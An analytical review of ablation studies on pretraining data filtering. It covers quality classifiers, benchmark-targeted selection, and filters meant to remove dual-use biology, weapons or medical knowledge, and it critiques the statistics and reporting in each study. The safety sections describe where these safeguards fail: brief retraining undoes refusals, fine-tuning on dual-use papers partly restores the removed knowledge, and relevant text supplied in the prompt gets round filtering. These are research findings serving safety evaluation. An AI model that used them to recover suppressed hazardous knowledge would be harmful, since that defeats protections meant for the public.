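With the algorithm and retention rate fixed, changing the classifier's examples moved the core score by up to 6.3 points. Two of the four sets of examples gave scores below the 36.9 that RefinedWeb reached at the same scale without such a classifier. This comparison is only suggestive because the scores come from two different tables, but it is consistent with the idea that a classifier with unsuitable examples can do harm.

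The evidence for a strict threshold is weaker. Keeping 10% of documents beat keeping 15% by 1.2 points on the core score, but the averages over all 53 tasks were nearly equal, at 21.4 and 21.5 respectively. Several of the MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they are of little use for comparing thresholds. Li and colleagues included nothing stricter than 10% in this comparison, so it cannot show where further filtering would start to hurt performance.

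Scores from different tables in the paper are hard to combine. Models trained on text prepared with RefinedWeb's rules score 24.1, 25.1 and 27.5 in three tables at the same scale, probably because the text's preparation differed in other ways. That 3.4-point spread is larger than the 2.7 points by which fastText filtering beat the unfiltered baseline.

Many developers mix filtered web text with sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books and program code. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with such sources, the core score rose by 2.2 points for C4 and fell by 1.6 for an early version of DCLM-Baseline. Whether the same sources helped therefore depended on how well the web text had been filtered. The researchers acknowledge that limited computing forced them to vary mostly one design choice at a time, and that they could not sufficiently explore variation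 between seeds.

### Filters added in sequence

*Mangosteen* reports a cumulative ablation of a Thai data pipeline. After each step, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and tested it on two collections of Thai tasks. They used SEA-HELM to measure text generation and instruction following, and the Thai LLM Benchmark to measure translation, summarising and question answering.

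| Training text | Documents | SEA-HELM generation | SEA-HELM average | Thai LLM Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | 202 million | 3.09 | 7.04 | 2.08 |
| + language identification | 175 million | 4.43 | 9.21 | 2.07 |
| + quality rules | 35.6 million | 12.29 | 17.64 | 2.50 |
| + deduplication | 26.0 million | 6.59 | 12.29 | 2.52 |
| + content filters | 25.1 million | 10.60 | 17.80 | 2.53 |

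The abstract reports that the generation score rose from 3 to 11, which is correct for the first and last rows. In between, the score peaked after the quality rules and almost halved after deduplication. The content filters, which target pornography, gambling and personal information, then recovered most of the loss. They removed only about 3% of the remaining documents, yet the SEA-HELM average rose by 5.5 points. Chance is a more likely explanation for at least part of this swing than unusual damage from gambling pages, because each row has only one very small model behind it. Repetition can't be the cause, because even the smallest version of the dataset held 38.6 billion tokens, well above the token budget. On the other benchmark, the last two steps changed the average by 0.02 and 0.01.

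The quality rules are the best-supported step because both benchmarks improved. The step combines adapted versions of the C4 and Gopher rules with a new minimum length of 200 words and a Thai list of offensive terms, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. The researchers also ran the full pipeline on the Thai part of FineWeb2, which its own developers had already filtered. This halved the number of documents and raised the SEA-HELM average from 11.34 to 15.68, while the other benchmark's average fell from 2.55 to 2.49. Equal quality from half the documents may be useful to a developer with limited compute for later processing, but only one of the two benchmarks showed an improvement in quality.

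*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline designed to remove bad lines instead of rejecting whole documents, as older pipelines do. To compare four configurations, the researchers trained one 530-million-parameter model per configuration on 10.6 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Configuration | Change from the row above | Tokens left after deduplication | Average score |
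|---|---|---|---|
| URL+LID | Address filters and language identification only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| DocFilter | Adds two sets of Gopher rules, limits on character types, and C4's bad-words filter | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| LineClean | Adds basic line cleaning, a new document filter, and a limit on how much cleaning may remove | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| FLUX-Base | Adds six line rules and drops the bad-words filter | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

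The last step raised the score by 0.77 points, but it made two changes. Dropping the bad-words filter may have restored useful pages, the line rules may have removed clutter, or one change may have helped and the other hurt. Training two more models, LineClean without the bad-words filter and FLUX-Base with it, would show which explanation is right. The two preceding steps have the same problem, since one adds four components and the other adds three.

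Line rules can only remove text, so the extra 6.2 billion tokens retained in the last row must come from dropping the bad-words filter, assuming the list of components is correct. In one passage, Gowtham and colleagues say that LineClean had already dropped this filter, but their list includes it as still active there, and only the list fits the token counts.

The paper also gives scores for the pipeline's stages: 41.23 after text extraction, 42.43 after the rules, 45.45 after deduplication and 48.22 after classification. As a cumulative ablation, these scores attribute 1.2 points to the rules and 3.0 to deduplication. But the configuration with almost no rules scored only 41.76 after deduplication, about half a point above plain extracted text. Deduplication therefore seems to have helped far more on filtered text than on raw text. If so, applying the rules after deduplication would have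 attributed most of the combined gain to the rules. The comparison is rough because it mixes two snapshots of Common Crawl, and single runs can differ by chance.

### More text for the same score

A better filter may keep more text, a benefit that accuracy at a fixed token budget doesn't measure. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-trillion-token English dataset from the Chinese company Meituan whose design depends on this benefit. The researchers found that standard rules were discarding mathematics, science and program code. One common rule, for example, often rejects pages full of formulas because it requires an alphabetic ratio of at least 0.8. The researchers lowered this limit to 0.26, removed five other rules, and exempted documents on mathematics, science and code from the rules. A model then rated each document's writing, coherence, completeness and safety,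 and they dropped any document that failed on at least one of the four.

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the full filtering stage with filtering by rules alone. They report that both gave similar scores, but the full stage kept about twice as much text. They conclude that model-based filtering greatly increases the amount of usable data.

A filter that runs after the rules cannot add documents, however. By the paper's own counts, the relaxed rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, and the model-based filter then cut these by about a third, to 23.2 billion. The doubling therefore makes most sense as a comparison with the standard rules, which would have kept 12.7 billion documents, since 23.2 billion is 1.8 times that number. On this reading, the gain comes from combining the two steps. The relaxed rules let more text through, and the model-based filter removes enough of the bad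 text that the score does not fall.

When one filtering pipeline leaves more text than another, the extra text makes no visible difference in a test run too short to repeat either dataset. A longer run would need more epochs on the smaller dataset. An ablation that reports only accuracy from the short run would make the two pipelines look equal, although the one that leaves more text is preferable for the longer run.

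Loosening any filter makes it keep more text, so higher retention counts in a pipeline's favour only if the score has not fallen. FLUX-Base kept 9.7% more tokens than the rule-based stage of DCLM-Baseline and scored 1.05 points higher, so Gowtham and colleagues make a stronger case for its retention than for the causes of their gains.

### When the judge changes too

Some recent filters have a large language model judge a sample of documents, then extend its judgements to the whole pool. The result depends on both the model and the method of extending its judgements. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method. It arranges documents in a tree, where groups of similar documents divide into smaller and smaller groups. The language model scores a sample from a group, and the algorithm keeps the whole group if nearly all of the sample is good or discards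 it if nearly all of the sample is bad. Otherwise, the algorithm samples from the smaller groups within it, so the model scores the most documents where quality is mixed.

The researchers trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, comparing filtered text with a random selection from the same datasets. The filtered text gave significantly better results across eight benchmarks. To reduce noise, they averaged accuracy over the last ten saved versions of each model, taken 50 training steps apart. This smooths out fluctuations late in a run but not differences between random seeds. They also averaged relative gains, which gives more weight to benchmarks with low scores. For example, a rise from 25% to 27% counts as an 8% gain, while a rise from 70% to 72% counts as less than 3%.

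Busa-Fekete and colleagues also compared their filter with FineWeb-Edu's, using the same prompt. They found that their filter selected better data, but they call the comparison inconclusive because a different language model had assigned the scores. The advantage could come from the tree or from a better judge. Training a FineWeb-Edu-style classifier on the new judge's scores would separate the two explanations. Comparisons between a new filter and a published dataset need the same caution, since the snapshots, text extraction and deduplication usually differ as well.

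### What "quality" means in these results

If quality were a single property of text, the dataset with the best ratings should produce the best model, and figures from Li, Zhou and colleagues allow a rough check of this. They trained a small model to imitate GPT-4o's ratings of documents for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, then used it to rate five datasets. They also measured how evenly each dataset's documents spread over 26 topics, using entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is a topic's share. An even spread would give 4.70 bits. The last column gives the average score over ten benchmarks of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens.

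| Dataset | Rated value | Topic entropy, bits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.610 | 3.73 | 44.26 |
| CuraWeb | 0.521 | 4.30 | 48.07 |
| Dolma 3 | 0.457 | 4.09 | 45.30 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.448 | 4.31 | 46.25 |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.392 | 4.38 | 45.73 |

Of the five datasets, FineWeb-Edu has the highest rating and the lowest average score. It is also the least varied, with nearly half of its documents in three topics. The datasets differ in too many ways to establish that this narrowness causes the low score, but they do show that a high rating does not guarantee a good model. Li and colleagues had similarly found that people's judgements of quality have limited value for choosing training text.

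The average score depends just as much on which tests it includes, and a different choice could reorder the datasets without any change to the models. CuraWeb leads DCLM-Baseline by 1.8 points, and almost 90% of that lead comes from three of the ten tests: MMLU, a harder version of it, and a set of math word problems. CuraWeb is 2.6 points behind on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. FineWeb-Edu has the best score of the five datasets on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and the worst on MMLU.

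In 2021, Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering of web text could lower a language model's performance on a wide range of tasks, contrary to the common assumption that stricter filtering always helped. Gao filtered Common Crawl with a quality classifier at different levels of strictness and trained GPT-like models on the results. He suggested that the classifier's score is only a proxy for usefulness, and that selecting too hard on a proxy harms the real objective. DataComp-LM later succeeded while keeping only 10% of its data, which is compatible with Gao's result because its classifier used different examples and was therefore a different proxy. The best threshold also depends on the amount of compute, and with enough compute, unfiltered text can give better results than filtered text.

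In *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025), Saada and colleagues questioned more directly what the classifier's score means. They studied classifiers trained to distinguish a small reference set of high-quality text from ordinary web text. Filtering with such a classifier improved benchmark results but did not necessarily make the model better at predicting the reference text, as one would expect if the filter selected similar text. Their explanation is that the classifier implicitly filters the reference set too.

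The reason lies in what the classifier computes. Let *h*(*x*) be the frequency of some type of document in the reference set and *w*(*x*) its frequency on the web. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, its ideal score is

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) / (*h*(*x*) + *w*(*x*)).

Suppose specialist essays make up 20% of the reference set and 1% of the web, and plain explanations make up 80% of the reference set and 20% of the web. The essays score 0.20 / 0.21 ≈ 0.95 and the explanations score 0.80 / 1.00 = 0.80. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only the essays and rejects the explanations, which make up most of the reference set. The filter favours text that is distinctive of the reference set, which may be a small part of it. A model trained on the selected text could then predict most of the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

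Saada and colleagues also controlled text quality by randomly shuffling tokens to different degrees. Models trained on progressively cleaner versions behaved very differently from models trained on text that a classifier had filtered more and more strictly. The researchers conclude that these classifiers may not capture a meaningful notion of quality. Filtering with the classifier still improves benchmark scores, so a developer who cares about those tasks has reason to use it, but the results are evidence against describing the selected text as better in general.

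### Selection towards the benchmark

A filter can raise benchmark scores by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. Suppose that 10% of a pool consists of exam-style explanations and a classifier raises their share to 50%. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, the model trains on 50 billion tokens of such text instead of 10 billion, and on 50 billion tokens of everything else instead of 90 billion. It will probably do better on exams because its training data contains more of the relevant facts and more examples of the format. It may do worse at tasks the usual benchmarks don't test, such as writing a complaint to a landlord.

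The resemblance can be indirect. FineWeb-Edu's prompt favours school-level knowledge, which ARC and MMLU test. The best classifier in DataComp-LM was trained on answers to instructions and questions, and most benchmarks consist of questions. FLUX, by contrast, openly targets its benchmarks with one of its two classifiers, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking. Gowtham and colleagues took the training questions of all nine benchmarks they evaluate on, measured how closely about a million web documents resembled any of them, and used the top tenth as positive examples. FLUX keeps a document if either this classifier or the one from DataComp-LM accepts it. The researchers also chose the two thresholds by comparing five settings on the same nine benchmarks.

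With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens, the FLUX model averaged 51.92 and the model trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 50.48. The filter had targeted every test in that average, so the 1.44-point lead is weak evidence that FLUX produces a better model for other purposes. A comparison without the classifiers is more informative about the rest of the pipeline. In that comparison, which used models with 1 billion parameters, FLUX-Base scored 48.53 and FineWeb scored 48.05, a gap small enough to need repeated runs.

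Removing copies of test questions does not address the problem, because pages that resemble an exam in topic and style without containing any of its questions stay in the training text. Gowtham and colleagues searched about 62 million documents for overlap with their benchmarks and removed 243. Li and colleagues removed text that matched MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline, and the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. These checks make it unlikely that memorised answers explain the gains.

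Mizrahi and colleagues defend these classifiers in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which introduced benchmark-targeted ranking. They argue that every selection method has a target. Researchers compare filters by benchmark score and keep the best one, so the benchmarks shape the data even when no classifier was trained on them. Naming the target at least lets others examine it. When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted a varied set of benchmarks that excluded the ones used for evaluation, their method still matched or beat the alternatives. Li and colleagues considered a related concern, that a classifier trained on instruction-style text merely brings forward gains a model would later get from instruction training. They found that their models still benefited from that training.

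The result on separate benchmarks is the strongest of these replies, because gains from merely imitating particular tests would not carry over to others. But its strength depends on how much the new tests differ from the old ones, and most tests for models at this stage are short academic or common-sense questions. A direct check for FLUX would be to build the classifier from eight of the nine benchmarks, evaluate on the ninth, and repeat this with each benchmark left out in turn. If the gains were much smaller on the benchmarks left out, most of the improvement would come from matching the tests.

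## Ablations of filters for dangerous knowledge

A filter for dangerous knowledge should lower a model's scores on one subject and leave its other scores unchanged, so an ablation has to test the model on that subject and on others. A quality filter, by contrast, succeeds if it raises benchmark scores. The unfiltered baseline also has to score above chance on the dangerous subject, because otherwise filtering can't lower the score.

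The best-documented ablation of this kind is Deep Ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A little retraining can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. They reasoned that it would be much harder to teach the model dangerous knowledge it had never acquired.

### The design of Deep Ignorance

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. One run took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. To reach that score, they put more science into the annealing text than the recipe they were following called for. This gave the filter something to remove, but the size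 of its effect applies to a training mix unusually rich in science.

The filter and the WMDP-Bio test draw on the same collection of papers. The test's makers released 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, including papers they had used to write the questions. O'Brien and colleagues extracted their blocklist terms from 15,231 of these papers. They kept a term only if dual-use papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology papers. The filter's second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a larger model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled. Building and running the pipeline added 0.83% to the computing needed for training, two thirds of it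 for generating examples and labels.

The filter targets the sources of the test used to evaluate it, much as some quality filters select text that resembles their benchmarks. The experiment shows what filtering can do when developers have thousands of examples of the text they want to remove. It is weaker evidence about dangers for which no such collection exists.

The blocklist has high recall and modest precision, so it catches nearly all the target documents and a great deal of harmless biology. Used alone, it removes 8.4% of pretraining documents and a slightly larger share of annealing documents. An ablation of the blocklist therefore tests the effect of removing a wide range of biology text, only part of which is dangerous.

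When O'Brien and colleagues filtered the annealing text with both the blocklist and the classifier, they replaced the rejected documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These are mostly harmless pages with biological vocabulary, so the share of scientific text stays about the same, and the replacement partly controls for topic. It also makes the two annealing filters harder to compare, because switching between them changes both how strictly documents are removed and how often the model sees the cleared pages.

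### Four filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining text and the annealing text with either the blocklist alone or both filter stages. The four combinations form a two-by-two factorial ablation, alongside an unfiltered model. The strong filter uses the blocklist alone in both pretraining and annealing, while the weak filter uses the blocklist alone in pretraining and both filter stages in annealing.

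The proxy average in the table is the mean of the scores on two versions of WMDP-Bio. One has the 868 "robust" questions left after removing those that are easily guessed. The other is a cloze version with 1,076 questions, in which the four options are never shown together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjust it for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. The scores are percentages, and they are the same in the revised paper that O'Brien and colleagues published at a 2026 conference.

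| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust questions | Cloze | Proxy average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 57.88 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 57.37 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 56.22 |

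Filtering lowers the proxy average by 8.7 to 9.8 points. A filtered model's score has a standard error of about 1.6 points on the robust questions and 1.3 on the cloze version. The standard error of their average is between 1.0 and 1.5 points, depending on how correlated the two errors are. The difference between two models then has a standard error of at most about 2.1 points, so even the smallest drop is about four standard errors. The drop also appears in all four separately trained filtered models, although there is only one unfiltered model to compare them with.

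The differences among the filters are much less certain. Their proxy averages span 1.1 points, and adjacent scores differ by half a point or less, which is well within the error from sampling questions. In the factorial average, using both stages instead of the blocklist alone raises the proxy score by 0.6 points in pretraining and by less than 0.01 in annealing. The annealing difference is near zero because using both stages there lowers the robust score by 1.4 points and raises the cloze score by 1.4. O'Brien and colleagues note that the blocklist alone gives the lowest proxy average, but repeating the experiment could easily change the order.

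The similarity of the four scores is also evidence against a general shortage of biology text as the cause of the drop. The classifier returns many harmless biology pages to the training text, so if such a shortage were the cause, models trained with both stages should have recovered some of the lost score. They did not, which suggests that the pages the classifier rejected had supplied most of the relevant knowledge. Removing the same number of biology pages at random would test this directly, but none of the 18 models that O'Brien and colleagues list as released was trained that way.

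The design also cannot separate the effect of filtering the pretraining text from the effect of filtering the annealing text. Each text can have no filter, the blocklist, or both filter stages, which makes nine combinations, and the table contains five. No model combines filtered pretraining text with unfiltered annealing text, or the reverse. This matters because the annealing text is only 9% of the tokens but contains far more science, and filtering it alone would be much easier. The researchers also released a model with a looser classifier threshold, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. The results table omits this model, so readers cannot tell whether removing about a ninth as many pretraining documents achieves the same effect.

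### General knowledge and an unstable test

The general average combines MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. This average rises by 2.35 points, from 55.53 with the strong filter to 57.88 with the weak one. The scores on the individual tests make it doubtful that the rise occurs because the classifier keeps general knowledge that the blocklist removes.

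| Test | Strong filter | Weak filter | Difference | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.21 | 44.82 | +1.61 | +0.40 |
| PIQA | 75.73 | 76.88 | +1.15 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 47.29 | 54.05 | +6.76 | +1.69 |
| HellaSwag | 55.90 | 55.78 | −0.12 | −0.03 |

LAMBADA accounts for 72% of the gain. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on 36 million tokens of multiple-choice exam questions, a format that LAMBADA does not use. The LAMBADA score rose by 7.6 points for the weak-filter model and 9.7 for the unfiltered one. A score that changes this much after so little training is weak evidence of which filter better preserves general ability. The MMLU difference is smaller but more believable, because applying both filter stages to the annealing data also raised MMLU, by 0.75 points, when the pretraining text had gone through both stages.

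The scores also differ between tables in the same paper. The unfiltered model gets 42.97% on the robust questions in the table of filter combinations, 43.20% in two other tables and 43.55% in a fourth. These percentages correspond to 373, 375 and 378 correct answers out of 868, so rounding cannot explain the differences. Most likely, the researchers evaluated the model more than once, and small numerical differences changed its choice where two answers were almost equally probable. The total and separate scores for the model trained with the strong filter must also come from different evaluations, because one table gives it 508 correct answers on the full test, while its scores on the robust and easily guessed questions correspond to 301 and 199, which add up to 500.

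On LAMBADA, the unfiltered model scores 47.08 in one table and 51.87 in another, while the weak-filter model scores 54.05 and 54.10. Small numerical differences are unlikely to change one model's score by nearly five points and leave the other's almost the same. The unfiltered model's two scores more plausibly come from different saved versions of the model or different evaluation settings.

These discrepancies don't change the main result, but they affect smaller claims. The strong filter's effect on the robust questions is 7.6 or 8.5 points, depending on the table. The weakly filtered model's lead over the unfiltered model in general knowledge shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5 with the second set of scores. The evidence is consistent with filtering doing little general harm, but it does not show that filtering helps.

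### Guessing and familiarity with the test

The 405 questions that three other models could all guess from the options make the filter look more powerful than it is.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Strong filter's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79 | 39.91 | 41.16 | −12.9 |
| 405 easily guessed | 73.33 | 49.14 | 56.79 | −24.2 |
| 868 robust | 43.20 | 34.68 | 33.87 | −8.5 |

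The effect is 50% larger on the full test than on the robust questions. The choice of questions also changes which filter looks better. The model trained with the strong filter scores lower on the full test, but the model trained with the weak filter scores lower on the robust questions.

The filter has its largest effect on questions a model can answer by guessing from the options. Such guessing takes some sense of what a true statement in biology looks like, and the filter removes text that teaches it. The weak-filter model saw more harmless biology and scored nearly 8 points higher on these questions.

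Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this explanation. They had a language model rewrite the dual-use papers with false content, then mixed the results into the annealing text of filtered models. They expected the misinformation to suppress the target knowledge further, but it often raised the test scores. They suspect that text resembling biological writing made the models better at exploiting shortcuts. A change in WMDP-Bio scores can therefore reflect familiarity with biological writing as well as knowledge of facts.

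Models can still guess the answers to some of the robust questions. The three screening models answered 696, 654 and 638 of the 1,273 original questions correctly without seeing the questions. The robust set excludes the 405 that all three got right, which leaves 291, 249 and 233 correct answers out of 868, or 34%, 29% and 27%. The filtered models score between 34% and 37% when shown the questions, so they may have very little of the target knowledge left. That would fit their near-chance scores on the cloze version. The comparison is loose because the screening models were much larger and probably better at guessing.

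A filter could also lower scores by removing exam-style pages, leaving the model less practised at multiple-choice tests. To control for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, first removing any that their blocklist flagged. The unfiltered model's robust score rose by 2.1 points and the weak-filter model's by 2.0, so the gap barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. If lack of practice had caused the gap, the weak-filter model should have caught up. Both models had already been trained on 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data that included multiple-choice questions, which probably explains why the extra practice made so little difference.

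### Retraining and information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues continued training the filtered models for 10,000 steps, on up to 305 million tokens of dual-use biology papers. The models improved but did not match the unfiltered model. Safeguards that the researchers had added to other models after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much of this training.

Filtering gave much less protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of dual-use papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but close to the unfiltered model with it. Filtering had kept facts out of the model's memory but had not removed its ability to read a passage and apply it.

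This limits what the ablation implies about a model with a web search tool, although a person with the same tool could find the passage without the model. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that runs a model on its own servers could use the result by giving trusted users access to a database of dual-use research and withholding it from everyone else.

A second safeguard, circuit breaking, partly closes the gap. It trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen topic. Filtered models with circuit breaking performed poorly even with the abstract in the prompt. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the model on dual-use papers and supplied the abstract.

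### How 2.9 points become 33%

The AI company Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025, the same month that Deep Ignorance appeared. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool, so new documents replaced the removed ones and both models in a pair had the same number of training examples. In Deep Ignorance, the filtered models repeated some text instead.

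On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. The headline figure is a reduction of 33% "relative". Dividing the drop of 2.9 points by 33.7 gives only 8.6%. The larger figure comes from first subtracting the 25% that random guessing would score:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. A reader who sees only "33%" could think accuracy fell by a third, from 33.7% to about 22%, which is below chance.

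The adjusted figure is also much less precise than the two accuracies. If ±0.4 is a standard error and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. The figure also depends on the assumed floor. If a model could score 28% without any relevant knowledge, for instance by favouring long answers, the same 2.9-point drop would be 51% of the unfiltered model's advantage over that floor. Chen, Tucker and colleagues, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, do not report a separate score for questions that are hard to guess.

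Applying the same calculation to the strong filter in Deep Ignorance gives the following figures.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Drop in points | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tucker and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7 | 30.8 | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all questions | 52.79 | 39.91 | 12.9 | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, robust questions | 43.20 | 34.68 | 8.5 | 47% |
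| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze | 36.34 | 24.44 | 11.9 | 105% |

The 12.9-point drop on all questions and the 8.5-point drop on robust questions are nearly the same share of the above-chance score. The last row exceeds 100% because the filtered model scored slightly below chance, which can happen by luck. The percentages don't show which team's filter works better, because the models, the training text and the mix of questions all differed.

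Chen, Tucker and colleagues score harmless abilities on a similar-looking scale, where 1 means no change. They use the chance-adjusted ratio for science and mathematics questions. For prose and program code, the score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a 3% rise in perplexity gives 0.97. Perplexity and above-chance accuracy respond to lost knowledge at different rates, so 0.97 on prose and 0.97 on science questions need not mean equal damage. The researchers found no significant drop on any harmless test at their chosen threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy.

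### A better classifier and a worse filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. They had no labelled documents, so they had a version of Claude generate some by answering WMDP questions for harmful examples and MMLU science questions for harmless ones. On this test set, a large model with written instructions had an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task.

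The large model needed too much compute to run on the whole pool, so the researchers added it as a second step after the small classifier. In the ablation, the small classifier alone lowered the weapons-related score, but the two-step filter raised it slightly. The researchers suggest this is because real web pages differ from the generated documents on which they had tested the classifiers. The second step may also have cleared pages that the first had correctly flagged, which would explain why the score did not fall. The slight increase could be chance.

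They chose the small classifier because it did best in these comparisons, then reported its result at one of several thresholds. The best of several noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. Training another pair of models at the chosen threshold would show how much of the 2.9-point drop remains.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document may contain only a few sentences of unwanted material. If a long history of a town includes one paragraph on how its doctors treated cholera, a document filter for medicine must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole history. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filters that act on individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

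The study used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because training models large enough to show dangerous capabilities was too expensive. It tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of the closely related field of biology. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, because even the study's largest models did poorly on the relevant benchmarks when trained on ordinary FineWeb. The "unfiltered" baseline was therefore trained on text that an educational classifier had already selected.

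Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated at least one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule captures whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute on these labels and ran it over the training text.

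They used the labels in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also excludes these tokens from the loss, but replaces each one with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from having them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models at a range of thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. For any given loss on medical text, the token filter left the model with a lower loss on biology than the document filter did. Testing a range of thresholds makes the comparison fair, because at one threshold per filter, a difference in how much text each removed could have favoured either one.

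### What "compute slowdown" means

For its largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the paper reports a compute slowdown of over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. The slowdown is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text.

The filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. This figure does not mean that filtering slows training, or that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much compute.

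Large slowdowns can correspond to moderate differences in loss, because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is training compute. A 30-fold slowdown then corresponds to 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to 56% higher loss. Token removal is still clearly stronger in this example, but it adds only about three times as much loss, even though its slowdown is more than 200 times as large.

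The figure of 7,000 also appears to fall outside the experiment's range. The models had from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. Training compute therefore grew roughly with the square of the parameter count, and the largest model used about 870 times as much as the smallest. For the largest model, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. Unless Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models below the range they give, the estimate extrapolates beyond the measured data. The figure of 30 for document filtering is well within the range. Rathi and Radford also set each classifier's threshold to maximise its F1 score, so the two filters may have removed different amounts of text.

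Loss can overstate the effect of token filtering, because the method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and also tested their largest models on exams and open questions. Models trained on filtered text scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On subsets of MMLU outside medicine, they did about as well as the baseline, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. For answers to common health questions, the paper reports a 10-fold reduction in correctness in one passage and up to a 20-fold reduction in another. Document filtering had a smaller effect on these answers. These results confirm that medical ability fell sharply, but they don't provide a second estimate of the slowdown.

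A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others, repeating the training with three seeds. After token removal, models refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline, without refusing other questions notably more often. After document filtering, they refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers' explanation is that the model only has to distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it has not. Consistent with this, the filtered models had trouble telling one medical field from another.

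Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. It is a large subject with plenty of text for training classifiers and measuring results, whereas text on dangerous techniques is rare and hard to separate from legitimate research. The slight loss in biology suggests that token filtering weakens a model in neighbouring subjects, and a target within biology would have more such neighbours.

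### What developers disclose

Public statements from developers rarely allow comparisons of this kind. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None of the documents they cited gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had evaluated the result. In their summary of the work, they give the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as an example of a report that mentions filtering without measuring its effect. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford described basic filtering as part of most leading developers' safety work, citing reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

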